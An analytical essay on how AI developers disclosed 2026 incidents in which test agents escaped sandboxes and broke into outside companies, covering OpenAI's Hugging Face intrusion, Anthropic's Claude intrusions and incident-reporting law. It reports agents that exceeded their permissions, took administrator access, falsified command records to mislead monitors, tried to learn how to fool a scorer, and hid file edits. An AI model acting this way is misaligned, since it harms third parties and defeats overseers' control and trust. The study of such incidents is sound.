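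A developer that weighs only its own interests will compare what it would lose by disclosing an incident now with what it would lose if someone else exposed it later. Suppose it would lose 10 units of money, reputation or anything else it cares about by disclosing, and 40 if it stayed silent and was exposed. If the probability of exposure is p, the expected loss from silence is 40p, which is smaller than the loss from disclosure when p is below 25%.

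The figures are invented, but the comparison suggests what might persuade a developer to disclose an incident. Outsiders can make exposure more likely by searching for traces, as the researchers who found the German wiki did. Critics can make late exposure more damaging to the developer by treating the delay as a separate failing, as Albanese did. They can also make prompt disclosure less damaging by responding to it calmly.

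The known cases probably make staying silent look riskier for developers than it is. Google's undisclosed incident became public because a newspaper found out about it, and OpenAI's wiki incident became public in the same way. Incidents that stay secret are missing from the known cases, so nobody can use those cases alone to estimate how likely an undisclosed incident is to become public.

### Whether candour is punished

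Many people in AI safety worry that a developer that publishes a long list of incidents gets alarming headlines, while one that publishes nothing looks careful. If this continues, candid developers will start to disclose fewer incidents. Outside critics may make the problem worse, since they can only criticize what developers publish.

Google's disclosures in the summer of 2026 support this worry. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had disclosed intrusions during tests, and Google was one of the few large developers that had not. A reader who trusted the public record in August would have ranked Google the safest of the four, although its model had broken into three companies in May and Google had known for weeks.

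One reply is that staying silent can also hurt a company. When the Gemini intrusions came out, the press also covered Google's decision not to disclose them, so Google had to defend both the intrusions and its silence, while Anthropic had to defend only what had happened. However, there is no good measure of which company suffered more, and Google did get seven weeks without bad headlines.

A second reply is that critics can change whom they criticise. When a developer reports an incident, critics can examine the account and then publicly ask the developer's competitors whether the same thing has happened to them. A refusal to answer would itself be newsworthy. A developer that publishes no card also deserves harsher criticism than one that publishes a poor card, because otherwise the easiest way to avoid criticism is to publish nothing.

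Developers also benefit from each other's disclosures. OpenAI's disclosure in July prompted Anthropic to search its own tests, and Irregular's warnings to its clients followed the same news. Without that first account, the other intrusions might have stayed undetected for much longer. But the benefit goes mostly to competitors and the public, so developers have little reason to disclose first. Legal duties to report could help by placing the same burden on every developer.

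Asking competitors works only if critics know what to ask. In this case they had a good lead, because Irregular tested models for all four companies. Anyone who knew in August that Irregular's test environment had been open to the internet could have asked Google whether Gemini had taken the same test.

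## Whether the published accounts are accurate and detailed enough

An incident disclosure is useful only if it is accurate and detailed enough for readers to judge what happened. The July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face is the best case for checking whether published accounts meet that standard, because the victim, the developer and two outside research groups all published accounts within six weeks.

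### How the Hugging Face story changed

The earliest account, Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), appeared on 16 July. It reported that an intruder had entered the company's production systems and accessed some internal datasets and credentials. The company had more than 17,000 recorded events to analyse. It could tell that an autonomous agent system had carried out the attack, but not which model the system used.

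On 21 July, OpenAI (2026) identified its own models as the attacker that had broken into Hugging Face. The models had been taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can turn a software flaw into a working attack, and broke in to look for the test's solutions. OpenAI named GPT-5.6 Sol and "an even more capable pre-release model", and called its findings preliminary.

Fuller reports followed on 26 August. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI's technical report was 37 pages long, while METR and Redwood Research, another independent research group, published 91 pages on how the agents had behaved.

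| | Hugging Face, 16 July | OpenAI, 21 July | Reports of 26 August |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents | A "swarm" of unknown size | Two models, with no number of agents | About 1,200 on a shared message board, about 700 of them in the attack |
| Duration | A weekend | No dates | Break-in from 11 to 13 July, preparations from 8 July, warning signs from May |
| Motive | Not stated | Stealing test solutions | OpenAI: stealing solutions. METR: mainly learning how the scorer worked |
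| Detection | By Hugging Face's own monitoring | "Internally", by OpenAI's security team | OpenAI made the connection on 20 July, after Hugging Face had stopped the attack |

The number of agents most changes how the incident looks, because someone who read only the July accounts could easily have imagined one or two programs at work. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), written jointly with Redwood, describes roughly 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another but that exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on OpenAI's internal research model and 5% on GPT-5.6 Sol. The agents recognised that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task, yet over 90% of the 533 already active on the board quickly joined in. OpenAI had first mentioned the board publicly on 5 August,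 in a talk at the Black Hat security conference.

The published accounts give different lengths for the incident because they count different things. A technical timeline that Hugging Face published later, quoted in Schneier (2026), *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*, covers about 17,600 recovered actions over four and a half days, from 9 to 13 July. OpenAI dates the compromise of Hugging Face's systems to the last three of those days. The figures are compatible because Hugging Face worked from logs on an outside machine that the agents had used, and those logs could include the agents' preparations. Neither period includes 19 July, when agents broke deeper into OpenAI's own systems.

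#### What the agents were after

The two August reports differ on what the agents were trying to do. OpenAI kept to its July explanation that they were trying to steal solutions, which Hugging Face had also inferred from its logs. METR concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the automatic scorer worked.

To pass an ExploitGym task, an agent has to submit a secret code that proves it broke into the target. Some tasks were impossible. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026), a summary by one of the investigators, reports that the agents found a universal way to cheat within four hours. But they believed that the scorer would read their transcripts and reject a code obtained by cheating, and they hoped that records at Hugging Face would show how the scorer decided. As METR understands it, OpenAI had never set up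 such a check, so the agents could have cheated successfully without attacking anyone.

METR's explanation seems better supported, because its investigators could read the agents' reasoning and messages as well as see their actions. Some agents may still have been looking for solutions, and agents did download private files belonging to CyberGym, another cybersecurity benchmark. Studying how to deceive an examiner is more worrying than copying an answer, because a model that learns to deceive one automatic check may try it on others.

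#### What OpenAI had noticed

The July account was most misleading about detection. After describing the break-in at Hugging Face, OpenAI wrote that its security team had "discovered this anomalous activity internally". OpenAI explains in its August report that the alert on 19 July concerned activity in its own systems that it had not yet linked to Hugging Face. The next day, staff found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' stored files and contacted the company. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials because of the attack, a detail Willison (2026) highlights in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*.

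What OpenAI discovered internally was therefore something other than the intrusion, which had ended a week earlier and was already public. On 17 July, OpenAI had contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected its own data.

OpenAI had also received warnings. In May an internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June a security alert led staff to an ExploitGym run with similar behaviour, but they advised that the run could continue. On 5 July, after heavy agent activity crashed an internal service, responders found that agents had taken administrator-level control of it. Cybersecurity tests resumed on 7 July, and the events that led to the intrusion began the next day.

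Axios describes these as warning signs that OpenAI "missed and failed to act on". OpenAI accepts that, in hindsight, some of them could have triggered an earlier response. The July account mentions none of them. Whoever wrote it may not have known about them, since OpenAI says the leaders responsible for incident response were unaware of the message board in early July.

The first account also seems to have merged separate events. It described the models moving through OpenAI's research systems until they found a machine with internet access. But according to the August report, the models got online through a service that supplied software packages, and their most serious movement through OpenAI's systems came after the Hugging Face attack.

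#### The questions left open in July

On 24 July, Fortune (2026) reported that neither company had given the exact date of the attack and that OpenAI's president had dodged journalists' questions. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, a commentary from the Institute for Law & AI (Arnold and Llerena, 2026), lists questions the public still needed answered. The first four in the table come from the researcher Stephen Casper and are about how alarming the event was. Arnold and Llerena added others about OpenAI's preparedness and plans.

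| Question | OpenAI, 21 July | By 26 August |
|---|---|---|
| What was the sandbox like? | Isolated except for a service that supplied software packages | Agents shared this service and its credentials, and could see one another's activity there |
| What prompts and incentives did the agents have? | A test that called for complex attacks | Instructions allowed only one route; no model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks |
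| How did the models differ from public ones? | Fewer refusals and no production filters | The main model's training had encouraged persistence and collaboration; OpenAI redacted further context |
| How hard was it to stop? | Not stated | Staff removed 22 administrator accounts and began to rebuild a cluster; they found another copy of the model family on 29 July |
| How and when did OpenAI detect it? | Internally, no date | Alert on 19 July, link to Hugging Face on 20 July |
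| Were there earlier warnings? | None mentioned | Several, from May onwards |
| How soon did OpenAI tell the victim? | No date | 20 July, the day it made the link |
| When would testing restart? | Not stated | Case by case, with new restrictions |

The August reports answer most of these questions well. Their least satisfactory answer is on how the models in the attack differed from those the public uses, which determines how worried an ordinary customer should be. GPT-5.6 Sol, a public model, took part in the attack but was running without its usual filters. OpenAI says that in early experiments the tendency to compromise infrastructure fell more than a hundredfold under production conditions. This is encouraging, but METR's investigation did not cover safeguards.

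Readers waited 36 days for these answers, although OpenAI added some facts to its July post on 28 July. It explained that the "pre-release model" was an internal prototype it had never intended to release, and that the agents had also used four accounts on other companies' services. It also said that no model planned for upcoming release had taken part in exploiting Hugging Face. That was accurate as worded, but OpenAI's written account did not disclose until August that a relative of its next model, Astra, had gained administrator access to OpenAI's own systems on 19 July.

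### How far outsiders could check OpenAI

Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood carried out the outside investigation. They had agreed to spend two days at OpenAI's offices, but OpenAI invited them back twice, for a total of six days.

The extra visits improved the report considerably. OpenAI had first supplied about 285 transcripts, selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. On the last visit, the investigators received 1,196 transcripts, including some they had already seen. These were selected by a simple search for agents that had used the message board. The investigators traced a random sample of messages to the agents that wrote them and concluded that the agents in this larger set had produced well over 95% of the board's relevant activity. They also learned only on that visit that a label they had taken for a phase of the agents' project was the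 name of a leading agent.

OpenAI chose the period under investigation, 26 June to 13 July. The agreement limited the inquiry to seven questions about the models and their behaviour. It excluded the May warnings, the later compromise of OpenAI's own systems, and the quality of OpenAI's safeguards and internal investigation. The investigators couldn't run the main model or search OpenAI's records themselves, though they could ask for more data.

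On 9 September, Senator Blumenthal's office (2026) released a letter to OpenAI that said, citing the New York Times, that the company had dictated the terms and allowed data on only one week. This is nearly right, because although the agreed period was 18 days, almost every transcript came from the last week. OpenAI had already explained to METR that the period ran from 26 June, when agents first gained administrator access to the package service, to 13 July, when the last meaningful attack on Hugging Face took place. METR's transcripts support the end date. The investigators also praised OpenAI for being forthcoming and said the exercise set an excellent precedent.

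OpenAI's reasons for the limits make sense for a study of the attack itself. But the limits also kept outsiders from examining the questions that could hurt OpenAI most, including why its staff let a test continue after the June alert. Readers depend mainly on OpenAI's own report for answers to those questions. CrowdStrike, a security company, helped validate key findings, but it was assisting OpenAI's lawyers.

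METR's mandate also didn't cover whether the attack belonged to a wider pattern. OpenAI calls the attack an "outlier scenario" caused by a rare combination of events. Yet its own report describes similar behaviour from May onwards, and its reviews found that probing of forbidden infrastructure increased during a training run that contributed to the main model. Outsiders have since found more traces. Fortune reports that agents edited a high-school teacher's chemistry wiki close to 30 times and requested one Vanderbilt University page tens of thousands of times. In his letter, Blumenthal treats such findings as evidence that the "rogue operation" was broader than OpenAI had acknowledged. They don't show that more agents attacked Hugging Face, but they make "outlier" harder to accept. According to Fortune (2026), Representative Pat Ryan said OpenAI had refused to answer when he and a colleague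 asked whether it knew of similar cases.

Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, a former safety engineer at OpenAI, argues that talk of models with autonomy or intent helps OpenAI avoid responsibility for neglecting basic engineering. The shared credentials and the decision not to stop the June run support her complaint about engineering. But a badly built sandbox doesn't explain why hundreds of agents joined an attack they recognised as out of scope. In its later account, OpenAI at least accepts both problems, describing the actions as misaligned with the assigned tasks and listing changes to its infrastructure.

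#### Redactions and altered records

OpenAI could remove any non-public information from METR's report. It limited direct quotations from the agents' chains of thought to thirty, citing intellectual property. The private version had more than a hundred, and the investigators paraphrased some of those that were cut. They state that OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions, apart from the cuts they mark. One marked cut concerns how the main model was trained and used.

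Such a statement is more useful than an unexplained redaction because someone who saw the missing material vouches for what remains. Its value still depends on the investigators' independence. METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth roughly $400,000. It also admits it worried that its report might discourage companies from inviting investigators in future, and says this affected some drafting and redaction decisions. METR stands by its conclusions, though its findings are probably more reliable than the warmth of its praise.

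OpenAI and METR also appear to disagree about whether agents falsified their records. OpenAI writes that it observed attempts to manipulate tool records, but that none affected the logs its graders or monitors ultimately see. METR found at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of its set, in which an agent made the record show one command while a different one ran. In one case, a command that should have printed one word appeared to return another. All the examples METR found were small tests, and the agents left visible traces when they set up the falsification.

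The two statements could both be true if OpenAI's graders and monitors use different logs from those METR received. But METR thought that a scorer that reads transcripts would have used ones like those it received. METR didn't see OpenAI's report before publication, and the agreement didn't cover checking that report's claims, so readers can't tell from either report whether both statements are true.

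The record of the messages may also be incomplete, because OpenAI copied the message board on 20 July, a day after agents had gained access that might have let them delete entries. METR thinks significant tampering is unlikely but can't rule it out.

The investigators also had far too much material to read themselves, so they used GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the attack, to analyse transcripts that often ran to millions of tokens (the word fragments that models process). Its analysis was often unreliable and tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agent it was examining. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to Hugging Face's private code under a harmless description, and the analysing model's summary didn't make clear that this was malicious and deceptive. METR couldn't rule out that the analysing model had lied. METR's counts of agents and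 messages are therefore more dependable than its descriptions of what the agents were thinking.

### Anthropic's second reading of its own incidents

Anthropic also had trouble working out what its models were thinking, and it later revised its explanation. Its July post described the first three intrusions by Claude models as "closer to operational failures". The models had called the internet a simulation in their chains of thought, and Anthropic assumed they believed this. In September, it concluded that the models had shown two kinds of misalignment. One was biased reasoning, meaning that they interpreted evidence in whatever way justified carrying on. The other was recklessness, meaning that they were willing to keep pursuing the task even when doing so could cause harm.

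The change affects what needs fixing. If the models had made an honest mistake, cutting the internet connection would solve most of the problem, but a model that would have attacked anyway also needs different training.

Anthropic's most informative experiment was resampling, in which researchers changed some of the evidence in an incident's transcript and ran the model again from that point to see whether it acted differently. When they made it clearer to Claude Mythos 5 that its surroundings were real, the model acknowledged possible harm more often but attacked about as readily as before, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

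The other models responded differently. Claude Opus 4.7 had recognised that its target was a real company but assumed that attacking it was part of the exercise. It attacked much less often once researchers added signs that nobody had authorised it. The internal research model had stopped when it realised its target was real, which looked reassuring in July, but it continued the attack in most reruns, so it may have stopped the first time by luck.

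Anthropic had several further pieces of evidence about Mythos 5:

- In its original reasoning, the model had repeatedly noted that its next step would work whether the environment was real or simulated.
- Fresh copies of the model, shown individual results from the incident without the earlier context, were much more likely to recognise them as coming from a real system.
- When researchers asked follow-up questions, the model sometimes admitted that its actions might have had real consequences. It was readier to do so when told that no outside observer would see the answer.
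- Interpretability tests, which examine activity inside a model, weakly suggested that it was sometimes less certain than its words implied.

This evidence supports recklessness better than biased reasoning. A model that says its plan works either way is not relying on a belief that nobody will get hurt. The comparison with fresh copies is less conclusive than it looks, because the copies judged the results without all the context the original model had. The original was told in its instructions that it had no internet access, which gave it a legitimate reason to suspect a simulation. Some of the difference between them may therefore reflect missing information rather than bias.

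Resampling shows what a model does in an edited situation, so researchers still have to infer why it acted as it did in the original one. A model's answers to follow-up questions may be explanations it made up afterwards, and Anthropic found these answers inconsistent. Anthropic also calls the interpretability evidence weak. It has not yet examined the fourth intrusion in the same depth or found a single cause in training.

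Anthropic now says that what Claude wrote did not justify such strong claims about what Claude believed. The monitor would have missed the Mythos 5 intrusion because it also relied on the model's written reasoning, which led it to conclude that the environment was simulated.

Anthropic attributes the error partly to its wish to publish quickly. Publishing quickly was worthwhile, because the July post made the main facts public and led to further inquiry. But Anthropic could have reported what the models wrote, left open whether they believed it, and published just as quickly.

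It has also released the full Mythos 5 transcript, which lets outsiders challenge the new interpretation in a way that thirty quotations from OpenAI's agents do not. Outsiders still can't repeat the interpretability tests, which require access to the model's internals.

### What outside testers add

Anthropic's agreement gives METR more freedom than it had at OpenAI. METR had six days on site at OpenAI, whereas Anthropic says it intends to give METR as much time as it needs, even beyond the initial eight weeks. METR can also read transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, so it can look for a wider pattern, which its agreement with OpenAI excluded.

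Outside testers sometimes produce evidence that developers' system cards don't contain. The UK AI Security Institute reported 19 unsanctioned actions across 122 runs in its own cybersecurity tests. At most about 16% of runs included one, since some runs may have included several. That rate is far higher than the six runs in 141,006 that Anthropic counted in July, but Anthropic counted only break-ins at real organisations, and an unsanctioned action can be much less serious.

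Anthropic's September assessment excludes an incident that the Institute reported in its testing of Mythos 5, which Anthropic plans to examine separately. The exclusion matters because Anthropic reported finding no coordination between agents. METR refers to reports that other companies' agents have also improvised message boards, and links to the Institute's account of unsanctioned behaviour. If that account concerns Mythos 5, Anthropic's conclusion would hold for the four intrusions but not for everything the model has done in tests.

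### Severity ratings and corrections

Developers rate the severity of their own incidents, and the rating depends on what they choose to measure. In September, Anthropic published a table that rated behaviour in the first three intrusions from green (least concerning) to red (most concerning). Mythos 5 received two reds and an orange. Opus 4.7 received a green and two yellows, although Anthropic had said in July that Opus 4.7's intrusion had the most serious impact.

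The ratings are consistent because Anthropic judged how worrying each model's reasoning was, not how much damage it did. The company whose data Opus 4.7 copied would probably want a separate rating for damage. Anthropic calls its ratings subjective but describes the behaviour each colour is based on, so readers can disagree with individual judgements.

OpenAI's descriptions are harder to compare. On 28 July it wrote that it had found no other activity "at the level of severity or scale" of the Hugging Face intrusion, but it did not provide a severity scale. Since the intrusion was the most serious event it knew of, the statement does not rule out a great deal of less serious harm. The technical report describes the internal data that agents reached at Hugging Face as "limited", which is much less informative than the details in the same sentence: agents ran code on 41 production machines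 and downloaded four private code repositories.

Corrections to a system card need to reach the people who read the original version. OpenAI revised the GPT-6 Astra card after launch to add a warning about the model's clean result in the test based on the Hugging Face intrusion, and the card's change log records the revision. Anyone who read the card at launch, including journalists covering the release, saw the result without that warning.

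OpenAI put dated updates above the original text of its July post on Hugging Face, so readers see the newer information first. But none of the updates corrects the statement that OpenAI's security team discovered the activity internally. Readers have to open the August report to learn how OpenAI found out.

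## What laws and codes require developers to report

None of the main American or European rules requires a developer to describe incidents, such as sandbox escapes, in a system card. California, New York and Illinois require developers to publish some information when they release a model and to report the most serious incidents to a state agency, which keeps the reports confidential. The European Union has similar rules.

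### What must be public at release

California passed its law, SB 53, in September 2025, and the other two states borrowed most of its wording. According to the archive copy in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the law covers "frontier models", meaning those trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. A developer must publish a transparency report by the time it makes such a model available to others, giving the release date, intended uses, restrictions and a few other basic facts. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk and say how far outside evaluators were involved.

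A developer may put all of this in a system card, so part of a card's content is compulsory. Everything on the list concerns what a model might do, not what it has already done.

A developer must produce a transparency report for a model only when it offers the model to a third party for something other than development or testing. The rule therefore doesn't cover OpenAI's internal research model, which did most of the attacking at Hugging Face. Large developers must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months, but the public doesn't see these summaries.

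SB 53 prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or how the developer manages it. A developer could break the law by writing in a system card that its models had never left a test environment when it knew that one had broken into a hospital's network. Leaving the break-in out would be much harder to punish, because the rule covers statements and exempts those that were reasonable and made in good faith.

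An earlier version of New York's RAISE Act prohibited developers from knowingly making materially misleading omissions in the documents it required, according to the National Law Review. The governor signed the final version on 27 March 2026. It is closer to California's law, according to the legal alert *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

 

The final text of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* refers only to statements. An earlier version also included the word "omissions", which would have been the closest any of these laws came to a rule about what a system card leaves out.

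Large developers must also publish and follow a safety framework that covers how they identify and respond to critical safety incidents. A developer that promises in its framework to list incidents in its system cards could face a penalty for failing to do so, but no state requires developers to make that promise.

### Confidential reports after an incident

The duty to report an incident is separate from the duty to publish at release. The table compares the three state laws with the EU's code of practice.

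| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 | EU Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | In force in 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027, with framework and audits from 2028 | Voluntary code, published in 2025 |
| Who receives the report | Office of Emergency Services | An office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency management agency and attorney general | The European Commission's AI Office |
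| Deadline | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days, by severity |
| What the public sees | Anonymised yearly summary from 2027 | Anonymised yearly summary from 2028 | Anonymised yearly summary from 2029 | No duty to publish the report |

The Illinois start date comes from MS Law Group's *Illinois takes aim at frontier AI* (2026), written before the governor signed the bill on 6 July. In all three states, a developer that discovers an imminent risk of death or serious injury must tell a suitable authority within 24 hours.

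The deadlines also start at different points. California's 15 days run from the discovery of a critical safety incident, so a developer could argue that the deadline period hasn't begun while it is still working out whether an event qualifies. In New York and Illinois, the 72 hours can start once the developer knows enough to reasonably believe that such an incident has occurred, which leaves less time to debate the question internally.

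The reports can be very short. A report to California must give the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether it involved internal use. OpenAI's first post about Hugging Face left most of the important questions unanswered, but in several respects it was still more detailed than California requires, although it lacked the date.

All three states exempt the reports from their public-records laws. Officials can pass them to other parts of government. The yearly summaries must be anonymised, so a reader could learn that developers had reported ten incidents but not which models were involved. The total would still be of some use, because if the public knew of only three such incidents, it would show that at least seven had not been made public.

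Illinois also requires an annual independent audit from 2028. The *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* gives the auditor access to unredacted material and requires the developer to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the auditor's report within 30 days of receiving it. The audit covers the section of the law on frameworks and transparency reports, but not the next section, which contains the duty to report incidents. An auditor would still look at incidents indirectly, since the framework must describe how the developer handles them, but nobody has to certify that the developer reported every incident it should have.

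Members of the public can also report incidents to the agencies, so a company that a model had attacked could file its own account. SB 53 protects staff responsible for assessing these risks if they tell the attorney general about a serious danger or a breach of the law, and their reports are confidential too.

### What counts as a critical safety incident

The three states define a critical safety incident in the same way. It is any of the following:

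- someone gains access to a frontier model's weights, alters them or takes a copy without permission, and this results in death or bodily injury;
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm;
- loss of control of a model causes death or bodily injury;
- a model deceives its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, outside an evaluation designed to elicit that behaviour, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk.

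A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The risk must also involve the model giving expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading its developer's or user's control.

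California's legislators added the condition of death or bodily injury late, according to *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does*, a forum post on the bill. Without it, developers would have had to report loss of control of a model even if nobody was hurt, and there would have been a much stronger case that the law covered the Hugging Face intrusion. New York's earlier text also listed critical failures of technical or administrative controls, which sounds closer to a failed sandbox than anything in the present definition does.

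None of the escapes and intrusions described so far is known to have injured anyone or caused damage near $1 billion, so only the deception category could apply to them. It applies only if the deception targets the developer's controls or monitoring, occurs outside a test designed to elicit it, and involves materially increased catastrophic risk.

### Three events tested against the definition

The table applies these elements to three of the best-known events of 2026. The answers for the two Mythos models are interpretations of the statute's wording, not rulings by a court or regulator.

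| Event | Deception against the developer | Outside a test designed to elicit it | Materially increased catastrophic risk | Reportable? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face intrusion | Arguable, with more support since August | Probably | Disputed | Uncertain |
| Malicious package from Claude Mythos 5 | Doubtful | Probably | Arguable | Probably not |
| Escape requested of Mythos Preview | No | No | Arguable | No |

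#### The Hugging Face intrusion

In July, Arnold and Llerena concluded that OpenAI arguably had no duty to report the intrusion. They thought the agents might have deceived OpenAI by trying to pass its test with stolen information. But one could also say that the agents had simply used every available means to finish their task, and nothing public at the time showed whether they had tried to hide what they did.

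The August reports strengthened the evidence of deception, because METR found that some agents had falsified the records of their commands. OpenAI says this never affected the logs its monitors see, but the statute may still apply. It covers a model that uses deceptive techniques to subvert monitoring, which arguably includes one that tries and fails.

Arnold and Llerena considered the setting less of an obstacle. The intrusion took place during an evaluation, but OpenAI had designed that evaluation to measure how well models attack software inside a controlled environment, not to elicit deception or an attack on a real company.

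They thought the risk element was the hardest to satisfy, because the financial harm was limited, nobody was injured and the link to some future mass-casualty event was remote. One could reasonably argue the opposite, because the statute requires increased risk, not actual harm, and the agents both carried out unsupervised cyberattacks and evaded control, which the statute lists as routes to catastrophe. But the statute sets no baseline for judging an increase, and almost any gain in hacking ability makes a future catastrophe somewhat more likely. If any such gain were enough, the word "materially" would have little meaning.

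If the intrusion qualified and OpenAI discovered it on 20 July, the day it linked its agents to the attack, California's reporting deadline was 4 August. OpenAI published a blog post well before then, but a blog post isn't a report to the Office of Emergency Services. It is not publicly known whether OpenAI also filed a report, and the confidentiality rules could keep one from becoming public.

#### The Mythos 5 package

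The statute requires deception of the developer. The malicious package that Claude Mythos 5 published, which led to a break-in at a security company, instead deceived the people and systems that installed it. The model's written claim that its environment was a simulation would have misled one of Anthropic's monitors, but that would count only if the model wrote it to mislead, and Anthropic's later investigation found no such plan.

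The risk element is easier to argue here because the model carried out a real cyberattack unsupervised, and Anthropic raised its estimate of catastrophic risk from misaligned behaviour after the intrusions came to light. So the event probably falls outside the definition because the model attacked outsiders without hiding anything from Anthropic. This is an odd result for a safety law, since the model's openness with Anthropic did not help the company whose database it entered.

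Anthropic identified the event on 24 July and published its account on 30 July. If the event had qualified, that timing would have been within California's 15-day limit but three days over the 72-hour limit that New York and Illinois have chosen.

#### The Mythos Preview escape

The test of Mythos Preview is the clearest of the three, because the model was told to escape. It then posted its method on public websites without being asked, which was close to the opposite of concealment.

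The definition may come closer to covering a much less famous incident from the same card than to covering a break-in at another company. An early version of the model edited files it had no permission to edit and kept the changes out of the change history. That is deception against the developer, so unless it happened in a test built to provoke it, the only remaining question is catastrophic risk. Anthropic rated that risk low at the time, which would count against reporting.

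#### Contrary readings

No regulator or court has publicly ruled that any of these events was a critical safety incident. California comes closest to claiming that one was in its lawsuit against OpenAI. Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) quotes the attorney general's claim that OpenAI's models "conceal and attempt to deceive monitors about their misbehavior". If a court accepted this claim, that would partly establish the deception element. But the claim is about OpenAI's models in general and doesn't address whether a particular event increased catastrophic risk.

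The lawsuit also mentions OpenAI's October disclosure that agents working inside the company could suppress alerts and disable monitoring. Those agents were interfering with the developer's own monitoring, which is what the statute is about. But openly switching off a monitor might not count as deception, even though it can leave the developer just as unaware of what the agents are doing.

### The European rules

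The EU AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents. The voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice sets out how. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from advanced AI, summarises the incident rules as requiring a first report within 2 to 15 days, updates every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and a final report within 60 days of its resolution.

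The EU reports must contain much more than the American ones. Signatories must give a timeline, the harm, the affected parties, the chain of events, the model's involvement, corrective actions and a root cause analysis. They must also look for incidents in outside sources such as press reports, and give users and third parties, including outside researchers, a way to report them.

The Code also covers cyberattacks whether or not the model deceived anyone, so it fits the Hugging Face intrusion better than the American definition does. Developers have five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach. It is less clear how far the European duty extends to a prototype that the developer never offered for sale. That doubt is weaker in this case because GPT-5.6 Sol, which ran a small share of the attacking agents, was already a public product.

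Signatories must also give the AI Office a model report, which describes a model's risks and safeguards, by the time they put the model on the European market. The report resembles a system card written for a regulator, and the developer doesn't have to publish it in full. The Commission can also request further information from developers under the AI Act, but their answers don't automatically become public. European officials may therefore know much more about a model than readers of its system card do.

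The Future of Life Institute compared developers' practices and found no published framework for reporting serious incidents at Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta or xAI. OpenAI has since published its September 2026 disclosure framework. Chinese rules from 2023 require providers to tell the authorities about unlawful AI-generated content and misuse by users. Those rules are mainly about content, so they may not cover a model that diverted computing power to mine cryptocurrency, as Alibaba's ROME did.

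### Investigations and the California lawsuit

Officials have so far relied more on general investigative powers than on the incident-reporting laws. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened a formal investigation into the Hugging Face intrusion in September 2026. At the end of the month he served OpenAI with a subpoena, which can demand far more than the short statement SB 53 requires. The California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) describes this as part of a wider inquiry into cybersecurity incidents involving the company.

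The legal power to demand information doesn't guarantee a full answer. The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026), citing the news site CyberScoop, reports the state's complaint that OpenAI supplied mostly public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders. OpenAI says it has engaged constructively with the attorney general's office. If the state's description is right, investigators with legal powers had learned little by November beyond what a diligent member of the public could find.

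Bonta sued OpenAI on 16 November. CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* reports that he accuses the company of creating a public nuisance and violating California's Unfair Competition Law. The press accounts mention no claim under SB 53, though the complaint may include one. Consumer law helps the state because Bonta can argue that OpenAI misled the public when it said its testing took place under strict controls and constant oversight, without having to show that a model deceived OpenAI.

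If a court accepts the argument that statements about safe testing can mislead consumers, developers may have to be more careful about similar statements in their system cards, whether or not an incident meets SB 53's definition. The court has not yet tested any of the allegations. OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem every major AI developer has found, and pointed to the technical and independent reports it has published.

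Bonta also called the Hugging Face attack "one of 80 known incidents". His office says OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents at least 80 times during testing but hasn't answered detailed questions about them. OpenAI disclosed six incidents in September under its new framework, but the two counts aren't directly comparable, because it's unclear from the press accounts how the state counts incidents, and one faulty test can produce many.

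California wants a court order requiring monitoring and secure test environments, and civil penalties of $2,500 per violation, according to Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026). If each of the 80 incidents were one violation, the penalties would total $200,000, although a court could count violations differently. SB 53 allows penalties of up to $1 million per violation, and New York's law allows up to $3 million for repeat violations. A court order would probably affect a company of OpenAI's size more than any of these penalties.

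Reuters' *California AG Bonta issues subpoena to OpenAI over AI cybersecurity risks* reports that Iowa's attorney general leads a group from 15 states seeking information from OpenAI about the intrusion. Pennsylvania's attorney general has joined a coalition with the same aim. The Pennsylvania Office of Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* (2026) states that OpenAI "released" an experimental model in July, but the main model was an internal prototype that escaped during a test. Although the error is in a press release rather than a legal filing, it shows that even officials investigating the incident can easily get basic facts wrong.

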